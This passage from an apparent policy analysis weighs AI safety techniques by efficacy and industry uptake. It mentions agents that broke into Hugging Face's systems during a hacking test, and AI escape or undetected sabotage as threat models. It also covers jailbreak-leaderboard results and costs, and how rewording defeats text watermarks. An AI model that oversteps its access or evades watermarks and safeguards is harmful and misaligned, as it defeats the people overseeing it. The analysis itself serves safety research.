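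OpenAI's approach is more limited. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to add a text watermark to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU over several weeks. An app built on OpenAI's API could still produce unmarked text, because the feature is off by default there. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

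OpenAI's own tests support this. At a 1% false alarm rate, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, and it fell to 17% in a test that changed a quarter of the words.

The law is probably the main reason for both decisions. Both companies cited it. OpenAI reportedly had a usable watermark by about 2023, but it began marking text by default only later, and only in the EU, where the law required it. Better technology may have helped, but it would not explain why OpenAI limited the change to the EU.

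The duty may still change what companies do, because enforcement has barely started. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that the EU's common technical standards for marking are unfinished. Poland's enforcement office, the first national one in the EU, opened on 28 October.

### What the mark does to prose and code

Many Claude users objected to the watermark, especially because they expected it to damage code. The business press reported that some cancelled their subscriptions, but nobody has published a count to compare with OpenAI's survey. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, without any published evidence that it worked.

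Outsiders could not test the complaint on Claude because they had no way to turn the mark off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) instead tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models. Each model answered 500 ordinary questions and attempted 364 programming problems, with and without the mark. The study also repeated the unmarked runs with different random numbers to see how much the answers vary anyway.

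| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How often a judge preferred the marked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Marked code that passed its tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked code that passed its tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Detector's score for full-length prose (0.5 = chance) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Detector's score for full-length code (0.5 = chance) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

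The last two rows give the probability that the detector rates a random marked passage higher than a random unmarked one. The detection rates for prose are at a 1% false alarm rate.

The mark affected prose no more than changing the random numbers did. On code, it had no measurable effect on Gemma but lowered Llama's pass rate by about three percentage points. Llama's margin of error extended slightly past five points, the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the results equivalent. So the complaint about code has some basis, but the likely loss is small.

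More seriously, the detector could hardly recognise watermarked code. Most of the programs were short, and the models had few choices to make while writing them. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

These results may not hold for Claude or ChatGPT. Nemecek and colleagues used small models, English prompts, a simple detector and a language model to judge quality. OpenAI's much better detection rates at the same lengths come from a different method and one favourable subject. Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of its watermark. It has not disclosed when the watermark switches off or how much of Claude's output this affects, so Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company's watermark could be inactive on much of the code its models write without outsiders knowing.

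### More marking without less harm

A watermark is supposed to help people who might be deceived by AI-written text, such as a teacher grading an essay or a shopper reading reviews. It helps only if someone runs a detector, the detector finds the mark, and someone acts on the result. The law directly requires only that companies mark their output and make it detectable.

Suppose the law raises the share of AI-written fake reviews that carry a mark from 10% to 90%. If review sites have no access to a detector, they will remove as many fake reviews as before. If a site gets a detector that catches 30% of marked reviews, it can remove 27% of the fakes (0.9 × 0.3). The fraudsters may then start rewording their reviews with an unmarked open-weight model, and the share it removes could fall almost to zero. Officials would still report that nearly all the big companies mark their text.

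Access is an obstacle at the moment because Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their detectors. Each detector also recognises only its own company's watermark, so a teacher would need access to several. The restrictions are reasonable, because cheats could use a public detector to check an essay and keep rewording it until the watermark disappeared.

A detector can also harm students by falsely accusing them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 student essays come from a marked model and students wrote the rest. A detector that catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones will flag 800 AI essays and 90 human ones, so about one accusation in ten is false. If students reword the AI essays and detection drops to 17%, the detector flags 170 AI essays and the same 90 human ones, so more than a third of the accusations are false.

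Even a correct detection can mislead readers about who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a detector may find Claude's mark in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. The mark could therefore cause trouble for people writing in a second language, although Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few marked words to detect. A missing mark can also mislead readers if they take it as proof that a person wrote the text.

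In a May 2026 study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) set out five criteria: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. "Effectiveness" means how well a technique distinguishes AI text from human text. These are sensible criteria for a watermark, but a method could meet all five without reducing cheating or fraud.

### Using a deadline or a staggered start as an experiment

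A new rule can create a natural experiment that helps researchers find out whether a technique reduces harm. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control gives a technique to one group and not to a similar one. The researchers then compare how much harm changes in each group.

OpenAI's decision to start in the EU creates such a comparison. Suppose researchers track the gap between students' marks for essays written at home and for supervised exams, which should shrink if fewer students secretly use AI. In invented figures, the gap falls from 8 points to 6 in EU universities, while in British ones it falls from 7 to 6. The estimated effect is:

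(EU after − EU before) − (UK after − UK before) = (6 − 8) − (6 − 7) = −1 point

A before-and-after comparison in the EU alone would have put the watermark's effect at 2 points. Subtracting the British change removes the effect of anything that influenced both places, such as a new kind of exam. The method assumes that the two gaps would have changed by the same amount without the watermark. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the gaps moved together in earlier years.

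Several things could spoil this comparison:

- British students who use Claude get marked text as well, because Anthropic's watermark is worldwide. The comparison would therefore show only the effect of adding OpenAI's mark, and not the effect of marking in general.
- Other changes might happen only in the EU at about the same time. Providers of older systems there had to comply by 2 December, so researchers could easily credit OpenAI with the effect of another company's mark.
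- Students and universities may react before the start date, because the rules were public well in advance.
- Text and people cross borders. An EU student could use a service outside the EU, and a British one could hand in text that a friend generated in France.
- A university with a detector may record more cheating even if its students cheat less. The gap between essay and exam marks avoids this because nobody needs a detector to calculate it.

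Teachers would also need access to the detector. As long as OpenAI limits access to researchers and expert organisations, the detector will probably have almost no effect on cheating, except among students who are already afraid of getting caught.

Researchers could also compare ChatGPT cancellations inside and outside the EU to see whether watermarks drive customers away. But the 2023 survey was about a ChatGPT watermark that a rival lacked, and in the EU the main rivals have the same duty. If few customers left, this would suggest that a shared rule loses OpenAI little business, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI was wrong to worry about acting alone.

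The August deadline offers another natural experiment, but a weak one. A system launched on 1 August had four more months to comply than one launched on 3 August. Companies knew the date and could bring a launch forward to gain that time, so the developers in the two groups may differ in how willing they were to mark text, which would bias the comparison. There are also too few large developers for the comparison to be precise.

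The deadline is more useful for measuring uptake. Researchers could repeat the survey that found machine-readable marking in 38% of image generators and compare the results. To measure the marking of text, they would first need access to every company's detector.

A staggered start offers a better comparison if the order is random. GitHub introduced its login rule group by group, so accounts that had switched could be compared with those still waiting. But GitHub chose the groups by what people did on the site, such as publishing software that others rely on. Attackers probably target those people more, so the comparison could hide part of the benefit.

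Medical researchers avoid this by drawing the order at random. In the 1980s, health teams in the Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine area by area in a random order, because they could not supply the whole country at once. Every area eventually got the vaccine, and the areas still waiting provided a fair comparison with those that already had it.

An AI company could do the same when it introduces a safeguard over several weeks, by choosing at random which accounts get it first. It would need to record the harm in the same way for all accounts, starting before the first group gets the safeguard. A few weeks would be enough to count complaints, cancellations and blocked attacks. To measure slower effects, such as a drop in student cheating, the company would need to leave at least a term between the first group and the last.

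## Adding up uptake across developers

An experiment inside one company can show how much harm a safeguard prevents there. The effect across the industry also depends on what other developers do, and average uptake is a poor guide to that effect. Suppose three of four companies with equally capable models adopt a technique that removes 90% of the harm wherever they apply it. Uptake is 75%, but the technique might remove 86% of all harm or none of it, depending on the type of harm and which company doesn't adopt it.

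### Harm that grows with use

Some harms, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or a coding agent deleting the wrong files, happen at a fairly steady rate. The victims aren't looking for an unprotected model, so each developer counts in proportion to the risky use of its models. The earlier example of a classifier that stopped about 40% of harmful attempts used this method.

Suppose the four companies account for 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of risky use. If only the smallest company does not adopt the technique, the technique removes 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the harm. If only the largest does not adopt it, the technique removes 0.9 × 0.40, or 36%. A survey would record three adopters out of four in either case.

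Market share can be a misleading measure of a company's share of risky use. A company with 5% of all conversations might have 30% of the conversations about self-harm if it sells companion chatbots to lonely people.

### Misuse by people who can switch models

Someone who wants help with a weapon can try another model if the first one refuses. So among the models capable of helping, the one with the weakest safeguards matters most.

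Suppose 100 such people start out evenly spread across the four models. Without the technique, all of them get what they want. With it, each protected model blocks 90% of the people who try it. The number who still succeed depends on how persistent they are:

| What blocked people do | Successes with three adopters | Successes with four adopters |
|---|---|---|
| All give up | 33 | 10 |
| Half give up and half try every other model | 66 | 22 |
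| All try every other model | 100 | 34 |

Against people who keep trying, three adopters achieve nothing except delay. Even four adopters let 34 people through, because each person gets four chances. (This assumes that the four safeguards fail independently. If the same people get past all of them, only 10 succeed.)

If three of four companies adopt a technique, the fourth company's model undermines the others only if it is capable enough. A model that knows too little virology to help with a biological weapon does no damage by agreeing to try. Many models can write a scam email but far fewer can solve a problem in a weapons laboratory, so which models matter depends on the harm. Three adopters may provide good protection until the fourth company's model catches up.

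### A catastrophe that any one developer could cause

If the danger is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, one failure anywhere could be enough. The chance of at least one failure is one minus the chance that nobody fails:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first developer's risk, p₂ the second's, and so on. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) combines developers' risks this way in the main version of its model of AI competition.

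Suppose each of the four developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the technique cuts this to 0.1%:

| Adopters | Calculation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.99⁴ | 3.9% | 33% |
| One | 1 − 0.999 × 0.99³ | 3.1% | 27% |
| Two | 1 − 0.999² × 0.99² | 2.2% | 20% |
| Three | 1 − 0.999³ × 0.99 | 1.3% | 12% |
| Four | 1 − 0.999⁴ | 0.4% | 4% |

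When three developers adopt the technique, the total risk falls by about two-thirds, whereas it would not fall at all if it came from determined people who can switch models. The developer that hasn't adopted it now accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining risk.

Real developers won't all carry the same risk, and the careful ones will probably adopt a technique first. Say one reckless developer carries a yearly risk of 3% and three careful ones carry 0.3% each. The total is again about 3.9%. It falls only to 3.1% if the three careful developers adopt the technique, but to 1.2% if the reckless one adopts it alone.

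The formula also requires the developers' risks to be independent, which is doubtful if the developers all rely on the same technique. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw makes the technique useless for everyone. The yearly risk with four adopters is then 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 3.9%, or nearly 0.6% instead of 0.4%.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which only the developer that wins the race can cause a disaster. The total risk is then an average of the developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning. In this version, a technique that slows its adopters can increase the total risk.

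With one reckless and three careful developers, all equally likely to win, the total risk is just under 1%. If the careful three cut their own risk to a tenth but fall behind, so that the reckless developer's chance of winning rises from 25% to 40%, the total rises to 1.2%. The total would stay the same if that chance rose to only about 32%. An EA Forum post, *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom*, makes the related argument that safety work can hold back cautious companies, while financial incentives may lead reckless ones to reject even convincing research.

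### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which shows how uneven safeguards are. The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies. They assembled 1,500 attacks by combining known kinds of jailbreak. They chose the combinations at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester chose them for the other 500.

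The team also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They tried every attack on a small sample of the requests, then ran only the successful attacks on the full set. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the requests in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
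|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is consistent with about three in every 1,000 working. The dollar figures also assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

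FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says the $58 attack on Grok works in every area, but the technical report counts any attack that works in at least one area. Even the expert-guided attacks included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

A zero in the table doesn't mean a model is secure. The tests left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal, a tactic that can work well against the strongest safeguards. They also covered only chat, so they don't measure the security of agents. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, suggests that a determined expert can break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in weeks.

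The scoring was also strict, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher. A language model judged the answers, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. However, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the models' answers were correct, so some of the "successful" answers may have been useless.

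None of this seems likely to explain a difference as large as 385 to zero.

### Defences that competitors already run

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To pass, a model must resist a set of common jailbreaks, so that none of them reliably gets it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection other companies' models already have, but passing doesn't certify that a model is secure.

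FAR.AI recommends meeting the standard with methods such as screening inputs and outputs, and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals. Companies already use these methods in their products and have described them publicly. For example, Anthropic uses classifiers, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

This points to a problem of uptake. Two companies had models that withstood all 1,500 attacks, so the others need to apply something similar. More research would be the remedy if nobody had a defence that stopped these attacks.

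Grok's results in biology support this explanation. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the other four areas stayed about as weak or got worse. If xAI could strengthen biology, perhaps it could have strengthened the other areas too. Another reason for the difference, according to Gleave, is that the line between harmless and dangerous questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry.

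Developers also have different priorities. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that when FAR.AI reports a serious jailbreak, one company may say fixing it is not on its roadmap, while another treats the same kind of result as an emergency.

Still, adopting these safeguards may be harder than the word "uptake" suggests. The strongest ones took more than a year of testing and improvement, and a published description leaves out much of what a company learned. FAR.AI tested the models from outside, so it couldn't tell whether Google and xAI lacked these defences or ran weaker versions of them. Nobody has shown that copying the published methods would bring a weak model up to the level of the strong ones.

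An attacker who can choose among these four models can pay as little as $58. Making Claude or GPT even harder to break would not change that minimum. Fixing Grok alone would raise it to $278, and fixing both Grok and Gemini would raise it above $14,000.

Switching models has drawbacks for the attacker too. FAR.AI points out in its announcement that someone who tries several may give up, or attract enough attention for a company's security team to catch them.

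### Later results

All four companies have released newer models since July. The testing company Gray Swan updated its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in early December. It lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest in November, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

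These figures show that models still differ, but not whether the gap has narrowed since July, because a single successful attempt is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts at a chemical weapons request would succeed 13% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. With 50 attempts, the figures would be 51% and 95%.

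A model's behaviour can also change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tested models from ten developers on biology questions during October and early November. Most results stayed about the same, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. A comparison of developers should therefore include the test date as well as the model name.

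Adding up uptake across developers also needs a common measure, which does not exist yet. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

### Open-weight models

FAR.AI's four models all run on computers that their developers control, so the developers can add a classifier at any time. But users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index of 56 models, therefore tests open-weight models without safety classifiers to simulate what a motivated attacker would do.

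A test of a closed model shows how much protection the outer layers can provide. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and describes the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused test requests about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of genetic material. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of these requests even without the classifiers. OpenAI could not have taken the early version back if it had published the weights.

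Open-weight models are also easy to break. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's May report on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked on it unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for their leaderboard. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

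How much open-weight models matter depends on the type of harm. If the harm grows with use, an open-weight model matters only in proportion to its share of risky use. But when people who misuse models can switch between them, the most capable open-weight model limits what other developers' safeguards can achieve. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

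Safeguards on closed models would then mainly delay misuse. If open-weight models reach each dangerous ability eight months after closed ones, full uptake among closed developers delays its misuse by about eight months. Software companies could use that time to fix security holes, for example. The delay may be getting shorter. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the US.

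A developer that adopts a better technique today also can't apply it to copies people have already downloaded. The protection has to be in the model before release, as it is with filtered training data. Gleave thinks filtering has not become standard because companies don't want to interfere with the most expensive stage of training. Tamper-resistant training would help too, but none of the ten open-weight developers in the earlier survey of documents mentioned using it.

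### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Each calculation so far has assumed that a developer adopts the technique and changes nothing else. The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, does not make that assumption. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with the puzzle of how the AI systems in use could be just as risky as before, several years after researchers find a cheap way to align many systems and tell every company and government about it.

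The model sets a maximum performance that a developer can reach at each level of safety. A better safety technique raises that maximum. The developer can then keep its performance the same and become safer, or build something more powerful at the same risk. Competition pushes it towards more power. Modeling Cooperation, the organisation that built the web app with Trager, compares this to people taking more risks because they are wearing seatbelts or bicycle helmets.

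The argument assumes that all developers know about the technique, that higher performance improves their chances of beating rivals, and that each chooses its own level of risk. It is strongest when a disaster would also hurt people outside the company and no regulator sets a minimum level of safety.

A simplified version shows how the whole benefit can disappear. (It uses payoffs like those of Jensen and colleagues but leaves out the cost of computing.) Four identical developers each choose a level of performance. A developer's risk of causing a disaster, r, is its performance multiplied by c, the risk per unit of performance. Its chance of winning, q, is its share of the four developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses D. Write S for the chance that nobody causes a disaster.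 Each developer then expects to gain:

S × q − (1 − S) × D

Higher performance raises q and lowers S. Each developer increases its performance until the two effects cancel out, which happens when:

r ÷ (1 − r) = 3 ÷ (4 + 16D)

If a disaster would be about 18 times as bad for each developer as the prize would be good, r is about 1%, as in the earlier example. The formula does not include c, so if a technique cuts the risk per unit of performance to a tenth, every developer raises its performance tenfold and the total risk stays at 3.9%. No developer gains an advantage either, because all four are still level.

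The result changes if developers reach a limit on performance. Suppose a shortage of chips limits them to three times their current performance. A technique that halves c still doesn't reduce risk, because developers double their performance. But if a technique cuts c to a tenth, they can only triple it, so each developer's risk falls to 0.3% and the total to 1.2%. Similarly, Modeling Cooperation finds that small safety improvements may not help at all, while larger ones help once developers reach the limit. Developers that care little about safety may already be at the limit, so a new technique would reduce their risk immediately.

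A technique would leave the world at greater risk than before only if developers responded even more strongly. In the simplified version, a technique that cuts c to a tenth would increase risk only if performance rose more than tenfold. According to Modeling Cooperation, risk can increase in the full model only if the technique works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. It considers both assumptions restrictive and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

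There are other reasons to doubt that developers would cancel out the whole benefit. Performance costs money, and when the simplified version includes that cost, developers stop sooner and some of the benefit remains. Customers may also refuse to buy unsafe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a developer might gain little by giving up safety for performance.

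The model also assumes that developers know how risky their systems are. A developer that ignores its risk has no reason to respond when the risk falls. But a developer that overestimates how well a technique works might take on more risk than the technique removes.

Safeguards affect when companies release models. According to FAR.AI's announcement, one company delayed a launch until it could put stronger biological and cyber safeguards in place. A cheaper or faster safeguard would presumably have brought the launch forward, so some of its benefit would have gone into releasing a powerful model sooner. But the delay also meant the model was better protected at release, and one launch can't show which effect was larger. To measure this, researchers would need to know what each company would have released, and when, without the safeguard.

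## Deciding which techniques to support

A funder choosing between two safety techniques can multiply each one's efficacy by its uptake. Suppose technique A stops 95% of a harm but its adopters account for 10% of risky use, while technique B stops 40% and its adopters account for 80%. If adopters apply each technique fully and as designed, A removes 9.5% of the harm (0.95 × 0.10) and B removes 32% (0.40 × 0.80).

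B is far ahead today, but A's uptake could change. Say there is a 30% chance that a law soon raises it to 90%. A's expected value is then:

0.3 × (0.95 × 0.90) + 0.7 × (0.95 × 0.10) = 0.323, or about 32%

That makes the two techniques equal, but only if the law takes effect at once. Suppose instead that A is useful for five years before newer models make it obsolete, and that the harm is the same each year. The table gives the average share of the harm that A removes over those years, to compare with B's 32%:

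| Chance of the law | No delay | Two-year delay | Four-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| 30% | 32% | 23% | 14% |
| 50% | 48% | 32% | 17% |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 22% |

With a two-year delay, the law needs about a 49% chance of passing for A to match B. With a four-year delay, A would fall short even if the law were certain to pass. But if the harm doubles every year as models improve, the early years matter much less, and the required chance with a two-year delay falls to 33%.

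Health economists make similar calculations for drugs. In *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation*, Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues (2020) studied ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots after a heart attack. They estimated that Swedish patients lost 2,941 years of healthy life between 2011 and 2015 because doctors did not all prescribe it from the start. Doctors hardly used it in the first year, which caused 44% of the loss. Another 34% came from average use never rising above 79%, and the remaining 22% from the time it took to reach that level.

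A funder can use the same breakdown to decide what to pay for. If most of the loss will come from delay, software that companies can install immediately may help more than another study. If a few companies will never adopt the technique voluntarily, a law may be the only way to make them do so.

### What the calculation leaves out

Companies that adopt A only because a law forces them to may implement it badly. If A stops only 60% of the harm under the law, its expected value falls from 32% to 23%. The EU's watermark law has already shown that companies can comply very narrowly.

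A and B may also overlap. If B already removes 32% of the harm and A works equally well on what is left, a law requiring A would remove about another 58% of the original harm, rather than 85.5%. And if people can switch to an unprotected model, 90% uptake may achieve very little.

The calculation also treats efficacy and cost as fixed. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* (Heggie, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 methodological studies in health economics and found that the earlier methods for valuing wider use made the same assumption. In practice, the first users may spend heavily to set up a technique, and later users can learn from their mistakes.

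### What a decision would change

A funder needs to know how much harm its own money would prevent, which is different from how much a technique prevents in total. Using the same figures, with a 30% chance of an immediate law, here is what some possible improvements would achieve:

| Improvement | Extra harm removed |
|---|---|
| Raise A's efficacy from 95% to 99% | 1.4 points |
| Raise A's voluntary uptake from 10% to 20% | 6.7 points |
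| Raise the chance of the law from 30% to 40% | 7.6 points |
| Raise B's efficacy from 40% to 50% | 8.0 points |
| Raise B's uptake from 80% to 90% | 4.0 points |

The funder then has to divide each improvement's effect by its cost. If improving B's efficacy costs $5 million and doubling A's voluntary uptake costs $1 million, improving B removes 1.6 points per million dollars and doubling A's uptake removes 6.7.

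A researcher can use the same table to choose a project. Making A slightly more effective is the least useful of the five, although it might produce an impressive paper.

A regulator should ignore the 30%, because it is a forecast of what the regulator will do. It should instead compare how much harm each technique would remove under a law. At 90% uptake, A would remove 85.5% of the harm and B would remove 36%.

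### Research that a law or an accident could bring into use

Judging techniques by present uptake can be self-fulfilling. If funders abandon everything that nobody uses, nothing new will be ready when a law or an accident creates demand for it.

Demand for safety techniques can appear quickly, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. During a test of hacking ability, agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Around the same time, OpenAI found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that requires extra safeguards under the company's safety framework.

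OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which its more capable models use tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored activity. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that by October the company had also built offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models.

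The accident was not the only cause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's framework had already committed the company to pausing development at the Critical threshold.

OpenAI also had existing monitoring to build on, which covered its internal coding agents and its largest training runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says more generally that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

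The objection is right that judging techniques by present uptake undervalues some research, but an accident mostly helps techniques that are nearly ready. During a two-week pause, a company can switch on a monitor it already has, but it can't finish a prototype that needs two years of engineering. A funder who supports an unused technique should therefore write down what event would bring it into use, how likely that event is, and how long installation would take.

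Some research that fails this test may still deserve funding. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on techniques that fit into current AI development, but it also recommends investing in work that could take much longer to produce results, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI. A funder could reserve a fixed share of its budget for such work and judge it by scientific progress rather than uptake.

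### Safeguards that start at a threshold

Developers hold some safeguards back until a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and stronger security against the theft of model weights. A survey of Anthropic's products a month earlier would have found the full set missing, but this would not have been a failure.

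According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing the protections well before then, when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. When it released Claude Opus 4, it still had not determined whether that model needed them. The report says that switching them on early gave the company time to test and improve them.

The solution is to calculate uptake only among models that have crossed the threshold. If two of ten models have crossed it and both have the safeguard, uptake is 100%, not 20%.

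But "not yet" can also be an excuse. In a February post on its revised safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

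A developer may also prefer not to know that a model has reached a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports Anthropic's own argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare this, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The revised policy kept the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had also committed to having security strong enough to stop a government from stealing model weights at a later threshold, but the revision changed this commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. A funder who had counted that plan as future uptake would have been wrong.

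It's therefore reasonable to accept "not yet" only from a developer that published its threshold in advance and has already built and tested the safeguard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies. The exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, so outsiders have no published threshold to check them against.

### Cheap measures that look good

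Rewarding uptake could encourage researchers to produce measures that are easy to adopt but do very little. For example, a line under every chatbot answer saying that AI can make mistakes would cost almost nothing, and every company could add it within a week.

Multiplying by efficacy solves most of this problem. If the line prevents 1% of the harm and every company uses it, it removes 1%, much less than the 9.5% that A removes even without a law. However, this only works if the efficacy figure is right. If the line's inventors ran a poor study and reported 15%, the line would appear to beat A.

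Mistakes about a technique's efficacy matter more when the technique is popular, because uptake multiplies them. Overestimating efficacy by 10 percentage points adds 10 points to the apparent benefit of a technique that everyone uses, but only 1 point if uptake is 10%. So funders should pay for independent tests of the most widely used techniques first, especially those that companies may have chosen because outsiders can easily check them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research expects companies to choose techniques for this reason under some kinds of pressure.

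Low uptake can also be a reason to fund a technique. IAPS's *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a study by an AI policy think tank, considered which kinds of safety research give companies a reason to do the work themselves, because it protects their reputation, helps with regulation or makes their products more useful. A company will probably pay for that research anyway. A charity's money is likely to make more difference to work that offers none of these benefits, provided the work could realistically come into use later.

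### When a few developers matter most

For some harms, broad adoption is the wrong goal. If only three companies have models that could sabotage AI research without anyone noticing, it hardly matters whether 40 smaller companies monitor for it. If only those three did, a survey that counted companies would put uptake at 7% (3 of 43), even though the technique covered all of the risk.

This objection applies to counting companies, not to judging techniques by uptake. Weighting each company by its share of the risk gives the right answer for this kind of harm, but not for misuse by people who can switch models. For that kind of misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for safeguards at every leading developer.

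Adoption by a leading developer may also reduce harm beyond that developer's own share of the risk if others copy it. Suppose a company with 20% of risky use adopts B, and there is a 25% chance that this leads companies with another 40% to follow. B would remove 8% of total harm through the first company (0.40 × 0.20) and an expected 4% through the others (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.40).

Some evidence suggests that AI companies copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic says in its February post that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies have since added bioweapon classifiers similar to Anthropic's. This is Anthropic's own account, and the other companies might have taken these steps anyway.

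Companies can also copy a competitor's decision to weaken its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's weaker commitments as an excuse to do this. But Anthropic's new policy also commits it to trying to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

### Why efficacy studies still come first

Every new technique starts with no uptake, and a regulator can hardly require a technique that nobody has shown to work. A funder who looked only at uptake would never pay for the studies a regulator needs before requiring one.

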